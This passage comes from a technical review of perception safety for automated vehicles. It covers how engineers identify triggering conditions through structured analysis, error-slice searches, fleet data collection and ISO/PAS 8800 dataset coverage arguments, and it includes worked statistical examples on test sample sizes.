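Xing and colleagues built their method on two *ontologies*, structured vocabularies of things, their properties and the relationships between them. One covers the sources of perception problems, which are things the car must react to (such as a pedestrian), things it should ignore (such as a leaf) and conditions that alter the whole scene (such as rain). The other covers the stages of perception, from the emission or arrival of light to the classification of an object. Because the vocabulary includes relationships, analysts can also describe combinations, such as a barrel hiding a pedestrian's legs or water making a road reflective.

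The analysts then cross each property of a source with each affected stage and grade the effect of the worst case. For a movable obstacle in front of a lidar, they assumed a surface that reflects very little. They gave this the strongest negative grade for the intensity of the returning signal, and a weak one for the amount of signal. This led to the following row:

| Sensor | Source | Property | Stage | Potential triggering condition |
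|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Movable obstacle | Material | Signal reflection | A carton of poorly reflecting material on the road |

Finally, they rank the conditions on two four-level scales, one for likelihood and one for how critical the resulting error would be.

Of the 20 conditions tested on a campus road, 15 changed the sweeping vehicle's behaviour. Eight were risky, five made the vehicle hesitate, and two had an effect but created no hazard. Two of the risky cases were near collisions in which a safety driver intervened. In the other six, the camera failed to recognise a pedestrian and the lidar reported a static obstacle, so the vehicle tried to steer around the person when it should have stopped and waited. The poorly reflecting carton was not among the 15, despite the strong grade in the matrix.

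The results also differ by stage. All nine recognition conditions had an effect, among them a squatting pedestrian, a skateboarder and a person whose umbrella hid their head. Six of the 11 sensing conditions did. The researchers had called the recognition stage impractical to analyse theoretically, yet their plain list of unusual-looking people gave a higher share of conditions that had an effect than the sensing analysis, which had a firmer physical basis. The sample is small, however, and the researchers picked it as typical.

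### Taking the function apart

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the driving function. Its example, from the research company Virtual Vehicle Research in Graz, is emergency braking on a robot vehicle with four lidars. The paper first defines an easy operational domain, a one-way road in clear weather with dry asphalt and one stationary object at the end. It then adds one potential triggering condition at a time from a database based on ISO 21448 and a British classification of driving conditions.

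The analysts split the function into sensing, perception algorithms, decision and actuation. For each scenario they discuss with the developers which part the condition would affect, and how. One row of their analysis sheet reads, in shortened form:

| Condition | Affected part | Cause | Hazard | Ratings | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow: visibility below 500 m and precipitation above 5 mm per hour | Sensing | The lidar's range no longer reaches the object | The robot cannot stop in time | Severity 2 of 3, exposure 1 of 4 | Add radar |

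In one row, heavy rain leads to the same hazard through actuation. The lidar may detect the object, but the wet road lengthens the braking distance. An analysis limited to perception would miss this case. However, a single block labelled "perception algorithms" does little to help analysts find out why a learned model might overlook a squatting pedestrian.

### From potential to confirmed

The conditions in all these rows are only potential triggering conditions until someone tests them. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) describes how to confirm them with test software from the engineering company AVL.

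An engineer first translates the condition into limits on measurable quantities. Heavy snow, for example, becomes visibility of at most 500 m, light between 1 and 2,000 lux, and road friction at 0.8 times its normal value. The software then generates a matrix of test cases within these limits. The engineer compares the results with a nominal run without the condition, using measures such as the time left before a collision. A clear difference confirms that it is a triggering condition, and the matrix shows the threshold at which it begins to affect the results.

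The braking robot shows why the threshold is worth finding. It drives at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), takes one second to respond, might still be accelerating at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 5 m/s². The formula in the robot study gives the distance it needs:

d = 13.9 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² + (13.9 + 2)² / (2 × 5) ≈ 40 m

Snow therefore makes the sensing fail only if the lidar can no longer detect the object at 40 m. As a rough guide, the fog formula from the previous section gives a lidar return at that distance of about 62% of its clear-air value when visibility is 500 m, and 5% when visibility is about 80 m. Falling snow scatters light less evenly than fog and can add false points, so the real threshold could be quite different. But the system could easily pass a test at 499 m, which satisfies the visibility limit for "heavy snow", and the result would give almost no evidence of how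 it performs in a blizzard.

Friction could matter sooner. If the tyres limit braking, a factor of 0.8 reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s² and increases the stopping distance to about 46 m. A robot that begins its emergency stop 40 m from an object could then hit it even though the lidar had worked.

Such a matrix is only as reliable as its simulated sensors. Many simulators give the planner the true list of objects and remove only those that are hidden or out of view. Snow and other perception conditions don't change that list, so they would all appear harmless. The Darmstadt trees are meant to help close this gap.

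Engineers also need enough runs to separate an effect from chance. If the vehicle fails once in 100 nominal runs and three times in 100 snowy ones, the difference could easily be luck. Xing and colleagues ran a controlled test with ordinary obstacles and pedestrians three times before adding their triggering conditions. That was enough to show that the functions worked, but not to measure how often they fail under normal conditions. Xing and colleagues also write that they still need to quantify their triggering conditions. For example, "a strong sunlight behind the pedestrian" doesn't specify the brightness or angle at which recognition fails.

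### How complete are the lists?

The Tongji group claims that its method generates conditions "comprehensively and systematically". "Systematically" is easier to accept than "comprehensively", because a completed matrix covers only the rows and columns that someone chose. The 87 conditions for the sweeping vehicle came from seven sources: pedestrians, movable obstacles, roadside structures, leaves, litter, illumination and rain. Cyclists were not included, although the vehicle's camera is supposed to recognise them.

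The growth of CV-HAZOP suggests how much a careful first attempt can leave out. The original list, which took nine experts a year, had 947 entries. By 2022 it had 1,470, according to *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), which used 954 of them to select image changes for testing vision models. Some of the 523 additional entries may only divide older ones more finely. If half of them were new hazards and the rest were such subdivisions, the original list lacked more than a fifth of the hazards on the later one. The number still missing from the later list is unknown.

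Combinations are a bigger problem. The 87 conditions for the sweeping vehicle form 3,741 pairs, and the 289 stereo-vision hazards form 41,616 pairs and almost four million triples. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns that using the CV-HAZOP list as a target for test data leads to this combinatorial explosion.

Engineers often simplify by assuming that conditions act separately. The AVL software treats "heavy snow during night-time" as the sum of two independent conditions, and where both limit the same quantity, it applies the stricter limit. The scene therefore gets the darkness of night and the visibility of snow. On a real road, the car's headlamps also light up the flakes in front of the camera and fill the image with bright streaks, which doesn't happen in daytime snow or on a clear night. The software would include this effect only if an analyst had added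 it.

The lists also depend on who writes them. In a thesis on SOTIF analysis, Adee points out that triggering conditions may not be evident to experts, and that new phenomena appear on the roads over time. He also criticises the assumptions behind traditional techniques. One technique considers failures one at a time, and fault trees treat basic causes as independent, but rain, poor light and a wet road often occur together.

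Analysts can estimate how many conditions they missed with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose two teams analyse the same system separately. One finds 80 conditions, the other finds 70, and 56 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 80 × 70 / 56 = 100. Together the teams found 94, so about six are missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all conditions are equally easy to find. Engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the true total is probably higher, but even a lower bound would be useful. Zendel and Murschitz's team had the data for such an estimate, since several people analysed each location separately, but they merged the findings into a single list that doesn't show how much they overlapped.

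Engineers could also have a language model propose meanings for each combination of parameter and guide word. This would speed up the tedious part of the work, and the model might suggest conditions from fields the team doesn't know. However, the model's list would be weak evidence of completeness, because its training text may well include the published checklists and papers that the analysts read, so both lists could lack the same conditions. A fairer test would use conditions that engineers discovered after the model's training data ended, for example from recent crash reports, and count how many the model had proposed.

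### The case for an incomplete list

Defenders of structured analysis mostly concede that it cannot identify every triggering condition. Expósito Jiménez and his co-authors at AVL write that the number of real-world triggering conditions is infinite and that nobody can cover them all by hand. Zendel and Murschitz's team state that their checklist is "not considered final" and plan to add lessons from testing and systems already in use. They published it, invited outsiders to contribute and promised to moderate the changes.

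The main argument for structured analysis is that other people can use the written list of hazards it produces. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel and colleagues (2017) used a tailored version of such a list to compare five stereo-vision datasets and identify the test cases that none of them contained. They also found that nine stereo algorithms tended to have more difficulty with frames that contained listed hazards. The driving benchmark *WildDash* labels each test case with the hazards it contains, so researchers can measure how well a model performs on each hazard.

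A list of triggering conditions also helps after an accident, because investigators can check whether the developer had listed the condition, tested it, and found the threshold. If the condition isn't on the list, the analysis needs to improve, while a condition that was listed but never tested points to a management failure. Investigators can't make this distinction from the total kilometres driven.

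This is a good argument for using the lists on known hazardous scenarios. For unknown ones, it implies only that the lists will improve if someone keeps revising them. Adee observes that companies generally treat a safety analysis as a one-time product. If a carmaker finishes its list before launch and never adds what its vehicles encounter afterwards, the list will become less complete every year as new kinds of vehicles, signs and clothing appear on the road.

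## Finding triggering conditions from a model's errors

A learned model can fail for reasons that an analyst working through the lens, the image sensor and the lighting would be unlikely to list. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) tested whether an image classifier recognised a person in each of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The classifier was wrong on 6% of the photographs overall, but on 69% of those showing a woman in a hat, probably because it treated the hat as the main subject and chose the category "artifact".

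The best argument for starting from errors is that they show where a particular model fails, including on combinations of conditions that nobody thought to pair. Sensor physics shows where a signal degrades, whichever model receives it. The Tongji tests on the sweeping vehicle also support starting from errors, since recognition conditions had an effect more often than sensing conditions. Errors continue to occur after launch, so the search for triggering conditions can continue too.

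A developer with a trained model and labelled recordings can find thousands of errors in an afternoon. A single missed car is not a triggering condition, so someone still has to work out whether the misses have anything in common and, if so, what.

### Scenes that the known conditions don't explain

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, with two colleagues at the supplier Bosch, start from what experts already know and look for scenes that don't fit that knowledge.

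First, experts draw the known conditions as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021) leave the drawing to people because the number of possible diagrams grows exponentially with the number of variables, and data alone often cannot determine which one is right. The variables depend on the task. For false alarms from a motorway radar, an expert might include steel bridges and tin cans.

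The experts chose seven variables for missed cars in lidar data. Weather affects the light and how wet the road is, and both affect reflections from the road. Reflections can cause the model to miss a car, as can occlusion (another object hides the car) and truncation (part of the car is outside the field of view).

The team recorded traffic with four lidars on the roof corners of a car, mostly on European motorways, and trained a neural network to detect cars up to 140 m ahead or behind. A labelled car counted as missed if no detection matched its position. The paper describes about 20,000 labelled instances, but its counts by road type add up to about 200,000. The team used a random 80% of the records to calculate the probabilities in the tables and the other 20% as test data.

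Each table entry is the probability of a miss under a given set of conditions. The software calculates it by dividing the number of misses under those conditions by the number of cars under them.

The software next runs a p-value test on each record in a test scene. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 training records are fully visible cars on a dry road without reflections, and the detector missed 160 of those 8,000. The table then gives such a miss a probability of 2%. When a test scene contains a miss of this kind, the software counts the training records whose outcomes were equally likely or less likely. If there are 260 of these, made up of the 160 misses and 100 rarer outcomes, the p-value is about 260 / 10,000, or 2.6%. This is below the 5% limit that the team chose, so the record counts as surprising. The software flags a scene for the experts if more than 5% of its records are surprising.

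On average, this left the experts with 3.68% of the test scenes. Some of these will have been selected by chance, because a single surprising record is enough to select a scene with fewer than 20 cars. The formula also treats unexpected successes like unexpected failures. If the detector normally misses 97% of largely hidden cars, a scene in which it finds one can also be selected.

The experts then look at each flagged scene and try to name a condition that the network lacks. In the run they analysed for missed cars, they found no explanation for 29 scenes and at least one candidate for the other 33. Traffic density and vehicle size came up most often, in 20 scenes each. Five scenes contained cars loaded on a trailer, a condition that a list could easily omit. In eight scenes the experts saw mistakes in the reference labels, which are not evidence about the detector.

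Finally, the team adds a candidate to the network, relearns the tables and repeats the test. If the candidate explains some of the surprising scenes, the test should flag fewer scenes.

| Change to the network | Outcome tested | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Missed cars | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
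| Add traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Add road type | Missed cars | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Add vehicle activity (parked, moving etc.) | Missed cars | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Remove truncation | Missed cars | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

It is reassuring that some candidates were rejected, because this shows that adding a variable doesn't automatically improve the result. The experts left road type undecided because only 863 of the roughly 200,000 records came from urban roads.

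The evidence for traffic density is weaker than it appears in the table. The experts thought of this condition while looking at the same recordings that were used in the retest, so it still needs to be confirmed on new ones. The network also has no variable for distance, although the team's earlier maps of the area around the car show that the lidar system misses more cars at greater distances. Scenes with many distant cars could stand out for that reason alone. The researchers say a third, missing variable might explain the effect.

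Traffic density also changes how large the effect of occlusion appears, because dense traffic affects both how often cars hide each other and how often the detector misses them. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, corrects for this by weighting each traffic level t by how common it is overall:

P(miss | do(hidden)) = Σ P(miss | hidden, t) · P(t)

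The "do" means that the formula estimates what would happen if something hid the car regardless of the traffic. For largely hidden cars 40 to 60 m along the road and 30 to 40 m to the side, the corrected miss rate is 0.95, up from 0.79 before correction. Adee warns that a developer with a limit of 0.8 might have wrongly accepted the lower figure. The corrected figure better measures the effect of occlusion, but 0.79 is the right figure to compare with a limit on how often the detector misses hidden cars in ordinary traffic.

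### Searching for weak slices

Experts can review 62 scenes by hand but not 60,000. For larger datasets, software can search automatically for weak slices if it has a way to group the data. A *slice* is a subset of the data with a shared property, and it is weak if the model's error rate on it is unusually high.

The simplest way to find triggering conditions is to group a model's errors by label. Driving datasets rarely record what a pedestrian is wearing, so Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label each pedestrian's age, gender, skin colour, clothing and blurriness. A search algorithm then ranked every label and pair of labels by a score that combines the error rate with the size of the slice, the group of pedestrians who share those labels. For the two road datasets in the table below, the team kept only slices with at least 1.5 times the average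 error.

CLIP makes mistakes, and mislabelled pedestrians dilute both groups in a comparison. The team corrects for this with a formula. Let a be the share of "dark clothing" labels that are right, and b the share of "bright clothing" labels that are right. If the detector's errors don't depend on CLIP's, then:

true difference in error rate = observed difference / (a + b − 1)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, an observed difference of 10 percentage points becomes about 14. The celebrity photographs come with reliable labels, so the team could check the method on them. For women in hats, the observed error rate was 38%, the corrected rate 61% and the true rate 69%.

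The researchers applied the method to two published models on driving data. BDD100k contains many night-time scenes, and Cityscapes consists of rather grey street scenes.

| Model and dataset | Weak slice | Pedestrians | Corrected miss rate | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | Partly hidden, not blurry | 319 | 22.1% | 5.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | Dark clothing, not blurry | 508 | 21.0% | 5.7% |
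| SETR, Cityscapes | Adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% | 1.5% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | Dark skin, dark clothing | 591 | 9.2% | 1.5% |

It is odd that sharp images of pedestrians are harder than blurry ones, and the "not blurry" part of these slices may be an artefact of the labelling. When people checked 60 samples per label in BDD100k, CLIP's "not blurry" label was right only 48% of the time and its "blurry" label 71%. a + b − 1 is therefore 0.19, so the formula multiplies any observed difference by more than five. The occlusion labels are more trustworthy because they come from the dataset itself.

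The result for skin colour is better supported. In Cityscapes the two labels were correct 55% and 95% of the time, so the correction only doubles the observed difference. The difference could still partly reflect lighting or contrast, but a developer should follow it up.

On a third dataset, which contains railway scenes, the corrected miss rate for one slice was exactly 100%. The reported gap between this rate and the average makes sense only if the formula gave about 110% and the result was capped at 100%.

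A search also finds slices that look weak only by chance. Nine yes-or-no properties give 18 single labels and 144 pairs, or 162 slices. Suppose each slice held 40 pedestrians and the true miss rate was 5.7% everywhere. Each slice would then have about a 2.5% chance of six or more misses, over 2.5 times the average, so about four of the 162 would have that many. Combinations of three properties would add 672 slices.

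The standard remedy is to correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% limit by 162, so a slice needs a p-value below about 0.03%. This makes small slices the hardest to confirm, and rare conditions nearly always form small slices. A developer can lose less sensitivity by searching one half of the data and testing only the top few slices on the other half. The Fraunhofer team's cut-off of 1.5 times the average removes small differences, but it does not change with the number of slices searched.

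*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) also uses a language model to suggest conditions in words, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A second model scores how well each object in the data fits the description, from 0 to 1, and the software keeps a candidate if errors become more common as the score rises. The basic version uses the steepest rise in any window of the ranked objects, even a window of only five. With many candidates and many windows, some steep rises will occur by chance. A stricter version requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 5%.

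Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark of about 12,000 images, including 3,769 from the driving dataset KITTI. Three senior researchers defined 21 error conditions for object detection. Annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the errors that matched these conditions and another 21 for segmentation. The method reached a precision of 0.73 among its top ten results, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. However, the team had replaced all model outputs outside the experts' conditions with correct ones, so the score only measures how well the method recovers conditions that the experts had already recognised. The main reason for starting from errors is to find conditions that experts overlooked, and the score doesn't measure this.

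Other methods need no labels or descriptions. They group images by *learned features*, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its answer, and look for groups with many errors. This could reveal a condition that nobody has named, but a person then has to work out what it is. When Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three such methods on the celebrity photographs, one called Spotlight returned a group of 4,050 images with an error rate of 92% and no description. Another, Domino, put 64% of all misses into a single group, with suggested names such as "a photo of the vocalist person". The researchers looked at samples from each method's top group and found it hard to say what set the images apart.

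A group without a usable name is of limited use in a SOTIF analysis. Engineers can retrain on it, but they can't exclude it from the operational design domain, order more recordings of it or build a test for it. *CB-SLICE* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by searching inside models that base their decisions on named concepts. The names are then available from the start, but the search is again limited to the concepts someone included.

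### Collecting difficult scenes from a fleet

All these methods need recordings that contain the errors, and a labelled dataset may hold very few examples of a rare condition. Cars on the road encounter many more examples, but they record too many images to label them all. A thousand cars that each drive for an hour a day, with one camera at 30 images per second, produce 108 million images daily. Developers therefore program the cars to save a short recording when something suggests that perception went wrong.

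Disagreement is one such sign. If the radar detects a vehicle ahead and the camera model doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. The same applies if a small model in the car and a larger one in the data centre produce different outputs for the same image. A model's outputs can also be inconsistent over time. If the model first detects a parked car at 40 m, the car was already there at 80 m, so software can go back through the recording and mark the earlier frames as misses. This works particularly well for stationary objects because their earlier position is known.

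Driver interventions can also reveal perception errors. If the driver brakes hard for a pedestrian in front of a low sun when the system would have continued, the recording probably contains an error that matters for safety. Developers can collect such cases even when the system isn't in control, by running it in the background and comparing its plan with what the driver does. However, many interventions have nothing to do with perception, such as braking after missing an exit or because the car is uncomfortably close to a lorry.

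In *active learning*, developers choose the recordings likely to improve the model most, such as those it is uncertain about or those unlike its training data. After people label these recordings, the developers retrain the model and repeat the process, targeting the new model's weaknesses.

A collection built in this way is full of difficult scenes, so it can't show how common they are on the road. To measure that, a developer has to record how many kilometres the cars drove and how often each rule triggered. The recordings also become development data as soon as someone trains on them. If engineers train on all 500 spray scenes they found and then report good results on the same 500, they have learned little about how the model will perform in new spray scenes.

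### Distance from the training data

If unfamiliar scenes are the ones that cause errors, developers could look for unfamiliarity directly. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) argue that the field should define a *corner case*, the common term for a rare and difficult scene, by its unfamiliarity to the model. Existing definitions mostly list examples that people find difficult, and they ignore what a given model has learned. The paper cites a published list that counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler built their Level 3 systems to operate only in traffic jams.

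They propose that a new observation x with its correct label y is a corner case if its probability under the training data is close to zero:

P(x, y) ≈ 0

Corner cases take two main forms. In a *semantic* corner case, the scene looks normal but contains an unknown object, such as an aeroplane on the road. In a *covariate* corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole image looks different, as in fog. The same scene can be a corner case for one model but not for another. For example, fog stops being a corner case for a model once developers add enough foggy images to its training data.

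Taken literally, a finite dataset gives zero probability to every image outside it, so a developer's estimate of an image's probability depends on how they define "close" to the training data. The researchers average a model's learned features over the whole image and compare the result with the averages for the training images. They tested this with a model trained on Cityscapes, using images from India and a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night scenes. For each, the method ranked the new image as less familiar than an ordinary Cityscapes image in more than 99.7% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

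These figures probably overstate how well the method recognises weather, because the images also come from other places and cameras, and the method may be responding to those differences. Cityscapes images with artificial fog are a cleaner test because only the fog changes. On those images the overall result was about 85%, and it depended strongly on fog density. The visibility values in this table come from the fog formula in the section on sensors. Segmentation quality measures how well the areas a model marks overlap with the true ones.

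| Visibility | Foggy image ranked as less familiar | Segmentation quality, first model | Segmentation quality, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 67.8% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 300 m | 87.2% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 150 m | 98.5% | 68.5% | 51.9% |

Light fog was hard to recognise but also did less harm. Schmidt and colleagues take this as support for their definition, since an image in light fog is close to the training data. The evidence is encouraging but covers only three levels of one artificial effect. For unknown objects, they show a few pictures in which existing methods pick out a frisbee and a bear, and refer to earlier papers for the measurements.

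The definition also leaves out errors on familiar scenes. Partly hidden pedestrians are common in BDD100k, and the detector that missed 22% of those in the weak slice had trained on the same dataset. Their probability under the training data is well above zero, so they aren't corner cases in this sense, but occlusion can be a triggering condition. Conversely, a car may pass a building unlike any in its training data without making a mistake that matters. Unfamiliarity is therefore a good reason to call something a *potential* triggering condition and then measure the model's errors on it. Some developers also use such scores while the car is driving, to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

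### Errors that nobody counts

An error is counted only if a reference label contradicts the model's output. In the earlier example of the pedestrian in front of the low sun, the image may be so overexposed that the annotator sees only white and doesn't label the pedestrian. If the model also misses the pedestrian, the frame counts as correct. The worst cases of glare could then improve the model's measured performance. Annotators can avoid this by also checking the lidar points, provided the lidar worked.

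Labels also limit what a developer can confirm. The experts in the Bosch study noticed construction sites and cars on trailers, but the dataset had no labels for either, so the team couldn't retest them. Gannamaneni and colleagues limited their search to missed detections, because a list of what might cause false positives would have to describe almost everything else that can appear in a scene. Their method is therefore little help in studying phantom braking.

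In unlabelled fleet recordings, developers look for errors where models disagree or are uncertain, so they miss confident errors that all the models share. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 100 of 10,000 cars. If 40 of these are the same cars, comparing the sensors reveals 120 misses and leaves 40 undiscovered. Those 40 are also the most dangerous, because neither sensor can make up for the other. Comparing two models has the same weakness if both were trained on the same recordings, which is often the case when the vehicle's model is compared with a larger one in the data centre.

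Drivers will notice some of these cases and brake. To find more of them, a developer can have people label a random sample of the recordings that triggered no rule, with access to data from every sensor. This is slow and expensive because almost all the recordings will contain no serious error.

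## Arguing dataset coverage against a list of conditions

A developer can check a dataset against a list of triggering conditions, whether the list came from sensor physics, structured analysis or the model's own errors. The developer labels every recording with the conditions it contains, then counts the recordings of each condition. This is simpler than deciding how many recordings of each condition are enough, and what can be concluded about the model once the dataset has them.

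### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of data

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much as older safety standards treat software, as something engineers specify, build, check and maintain. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example from the British standards body BSI, lists the main requirements. The developer must define a dataset lifecycle, from data collection to maintenance after launch, and be able to revise the data when cars on the road reveal a gap. A safety analysis must identify *dataset insufficiencies*, their root causes and the ways they could make the model violate an AI safety requirement. The developer then writes dataset requirements to prevent or mitigate these insufficiencies and must link each requirement to an AI safety requirement.

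For the pedestrian in front of a low sun, the AI safety requirement might be to detect pedestrians at 40 m with the sun directly behind them. The safety analysis might show that the recordings contain no low sun because the test drivers worked from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. The dataset requirement would then specify a certain number of pedestrians recorded shortly after sunrise and shortly before sunset. If someone later deletes those recordings to save storage, the trace shows which safety requirement has lost its supporting data.

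*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2025) describes how a developer might do this in practice. It lists nine properties that ISO/PAS 8800 uses to derive dataset requirements, including completeness, representativeness and independence. It also applies HAZOP, fault trees and STPA to the data itself. For example, the HAZOP guide word "No" can lead an analyst to consider a dataset with no pedestrians at night.

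The example requirements are easy to check but only weakly related to safety. One sets a minimum of 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails, but 10,000 annotated images of the same street would pass. Another requires that no annotated pedestrian be more than 70% hidden. In its test cases, a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden passes and one who is 70.1% hidden fails, but annotators can't estimate occlusion that finely. The limit also excludes heavily hidden pedestrians from the data, although the car will still encounter them on the road.

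The specification therefore separates *dataset verification*, which checks whether the data meet the written requirements, from *dataset validation*, which checks whether the data suit the intended use. The 10,000 images of one street would pass verification but fail validation.

### Stop signs on British roads

Hawkins, who works at the University of York, takes a camera model that detects traffic signs and follows the requirements all the way down to the data. An analysis of the whole vehicle first sets how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers then work out how many frames of detection the car needs for each sign, and how much distance it needs to stop comfortably. This gives three safety requirements:

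- The model correctly detects stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 m.
- The model rarely reports a stop sign where none exists. The example puts this as a figure of 99% per frame.
- The model places each stop sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

Hawkins combines these into one performance requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. *Average precision* is the area under the curve of precision (the share of the model's detections that are right) against recall (the share of real signs it detects) as the required confidence varies. A detection counts as right only if its box overlaps the true box enough.

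Meeting the average precision requirement of 0.90 doesn't guarantee that the original requirements are met. A detector that finds 92% of the stop signs, places every box perfectly and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.92, but it misses the sign in 8% of frames, above the 5% limit. Hawkins requires a justification that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements. Here that justification would fail, and the developer would need a separate limit on recall.

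A robustness requirement then demands the same mean average precision across six features of the surroundings:

| Feature | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe | 3 |

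The developer in the example has about 52,000 images from German roads, showing 43 classes of traffic sign, and has to adapt them for a car in the United Kingdom. Five data requirements govern this:

| Data requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|
| Images are representative of the car's camera | The recording camera was a different one, but with comparable performance and the same resolution |
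| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Developers removed images of German signs that do not apply there |
| Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | Annotators received training, and colleagues checked random samples |
| Every sign has the same number of samples | Developers merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the many speed-limit images |
| Samples exist for each viable combination of the six features | Developers added synthetic images because the data had too little high rain |

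Two of these answers leave gaps in the dataset. Removing German signs does not add the missing British ones, and the UK regulations define several hundred signs, so a dataset with 43 classes cannot contain an equal number of each. Merging the wildlife warnings balances the dataset by redefining the classes, but it adds no images, so a developer who had 40 images of one warning would still have only 40. Most signs in the German images are also on the right of the road, while most British signs are on the left.

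In Hawkins's example, the development team sets aside 20% of the images in each class as "internal test data" and uses them to choose between candidate models. Because this choice shapes the final product, these images are development data in the sense used here. Only the verification set, which people outside the development team create, can provide independent evidence.

### Counting cells

The fifth requirement is the one about coverage. A *cell* is one combination of values, such as high rain, no fog, no glare, dark, 50% obscured and undamaged. The number of cells is the product of the numbers of values:

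4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

If each of the 43 sign classes needs every combination of conditions, there are 74,304 cells to fill. Even if no two of the 52,000 images shared a cell, 22,304 cells would be empty. Real recordings are much less evenly spread, because most show undamaged signs in dry weather.

The word "viable" allows the developer to remove impossible combinations, but an exclusion that sounds sensible can remove a real hazard from the count and raise the coverage figure. For example, both the sun and oncoming headlamps cause glare, and headlamps do so mostly at night. An analyst who considered only the sun might rule out glare in the dark, which would remove 432 of the 1,728 cells, a quarter of the total.

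### How many samples a cell needs

One image per cell shows that the dataset includes the condition. The developer needs more images to support a claim about performance, and a simple formula gives how many if the model makes no mistakes.

Suppose the model detects the sign with probability p in each independent sample. The chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. If p were below 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. So a developer who observes 59 successes and no failures can claim a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. In general, for a required rate p and a confidence C:

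n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(p)

Testing 1,728 cells takes 1,728 × 59 = 101,952 samples, or about 4.4 million if each cell is also split by the 43 sign classes. The table shows what smaller and larger test sets would support, again assuming no failures and 95% confidence in each cell.

| Samples per cell | Total for 1,728 cells | Detection rate shown in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10,368 | At least 61% |
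| 30 | 51,840 | At least 90% |
| 59 | 101,952 | At least 95% |
| 299 | 516,672 | At least 99% |

The first row is roughly what 20% of the German images would provide if they were perfectly spread over the cells, and the second is roughly what all of them would provide.

A zero-failure test also often rejects good models. A model with a true detection rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of detecting 59 signs in a row, so it would fail in almost half of the cells. A model would need an error rate of no more than about one in two million samples to have a 95% chance of passing all 1,728 cells. Developers can make the test fairer by allowing some errors and taking more samples. One failure in 93 samples or two in 124 supports the same claim as none in 59, provided the developer fixes the plan before looking at the results.

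Cells can also pass when they should fail. If the true rate were just below 95% in every cell, about 5% of the cells, or 84, would pass by luck. The simplest correction for 95% confidence in all 1,728 claims together raises the requirement to 204 samples per cell, or 352,512 in total.

All these figures apply to a success rate per sample, such as the 95% of frames in the first safety requirement. They do not apply to mean average precision, which is an area under a curve and has no such simple formula.

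### Why video frames don't count separately

The formula assumes that samples are independent. A car at 50 km/h takes 5.8 seconds to cover the last 80 m before a stop sign. At 30 frames per second it records about 170 images, all showing the same sign with the same damage in the same weather. If a branch hides half the sign and the model misses it in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

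Statisticians estimate how much such a group is worth with the formula

effective samples = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m the number of frames per sign and ρ the correlation between results for the same sign. With 30 frames per sign and a correlation of 0.9, the 30 frames are worth about 1.1 independent samples. A developer would therefore need close to 59 different signs in each cell. For the cell with a severely damaged, half-hidden stop sign in dense fog at night, that could take years of recording.

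The York dataset matches the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark in size and number of classes (43). That benchmark is a public collection with about 30 images of each physical sign. If it is the source, the 52,000 images show only about 1,700 different signs, or one for each cell.

Dependence also affects how a developer divides the data. If 20% of the images go into the test set at random, nearly every sign in it also appears in the training set, and the model can do well by recognising signs it has already seen. Abbaspour and colleagues list splitting consecutive frames this way as a common violation of the independence that ISO/PAS 8800 requires. They also count data that come only from the same streets and weather as a violation. They cite a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose training and test data include the same places. Mapping models performed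 markedly worse once researchers separated the data by location.

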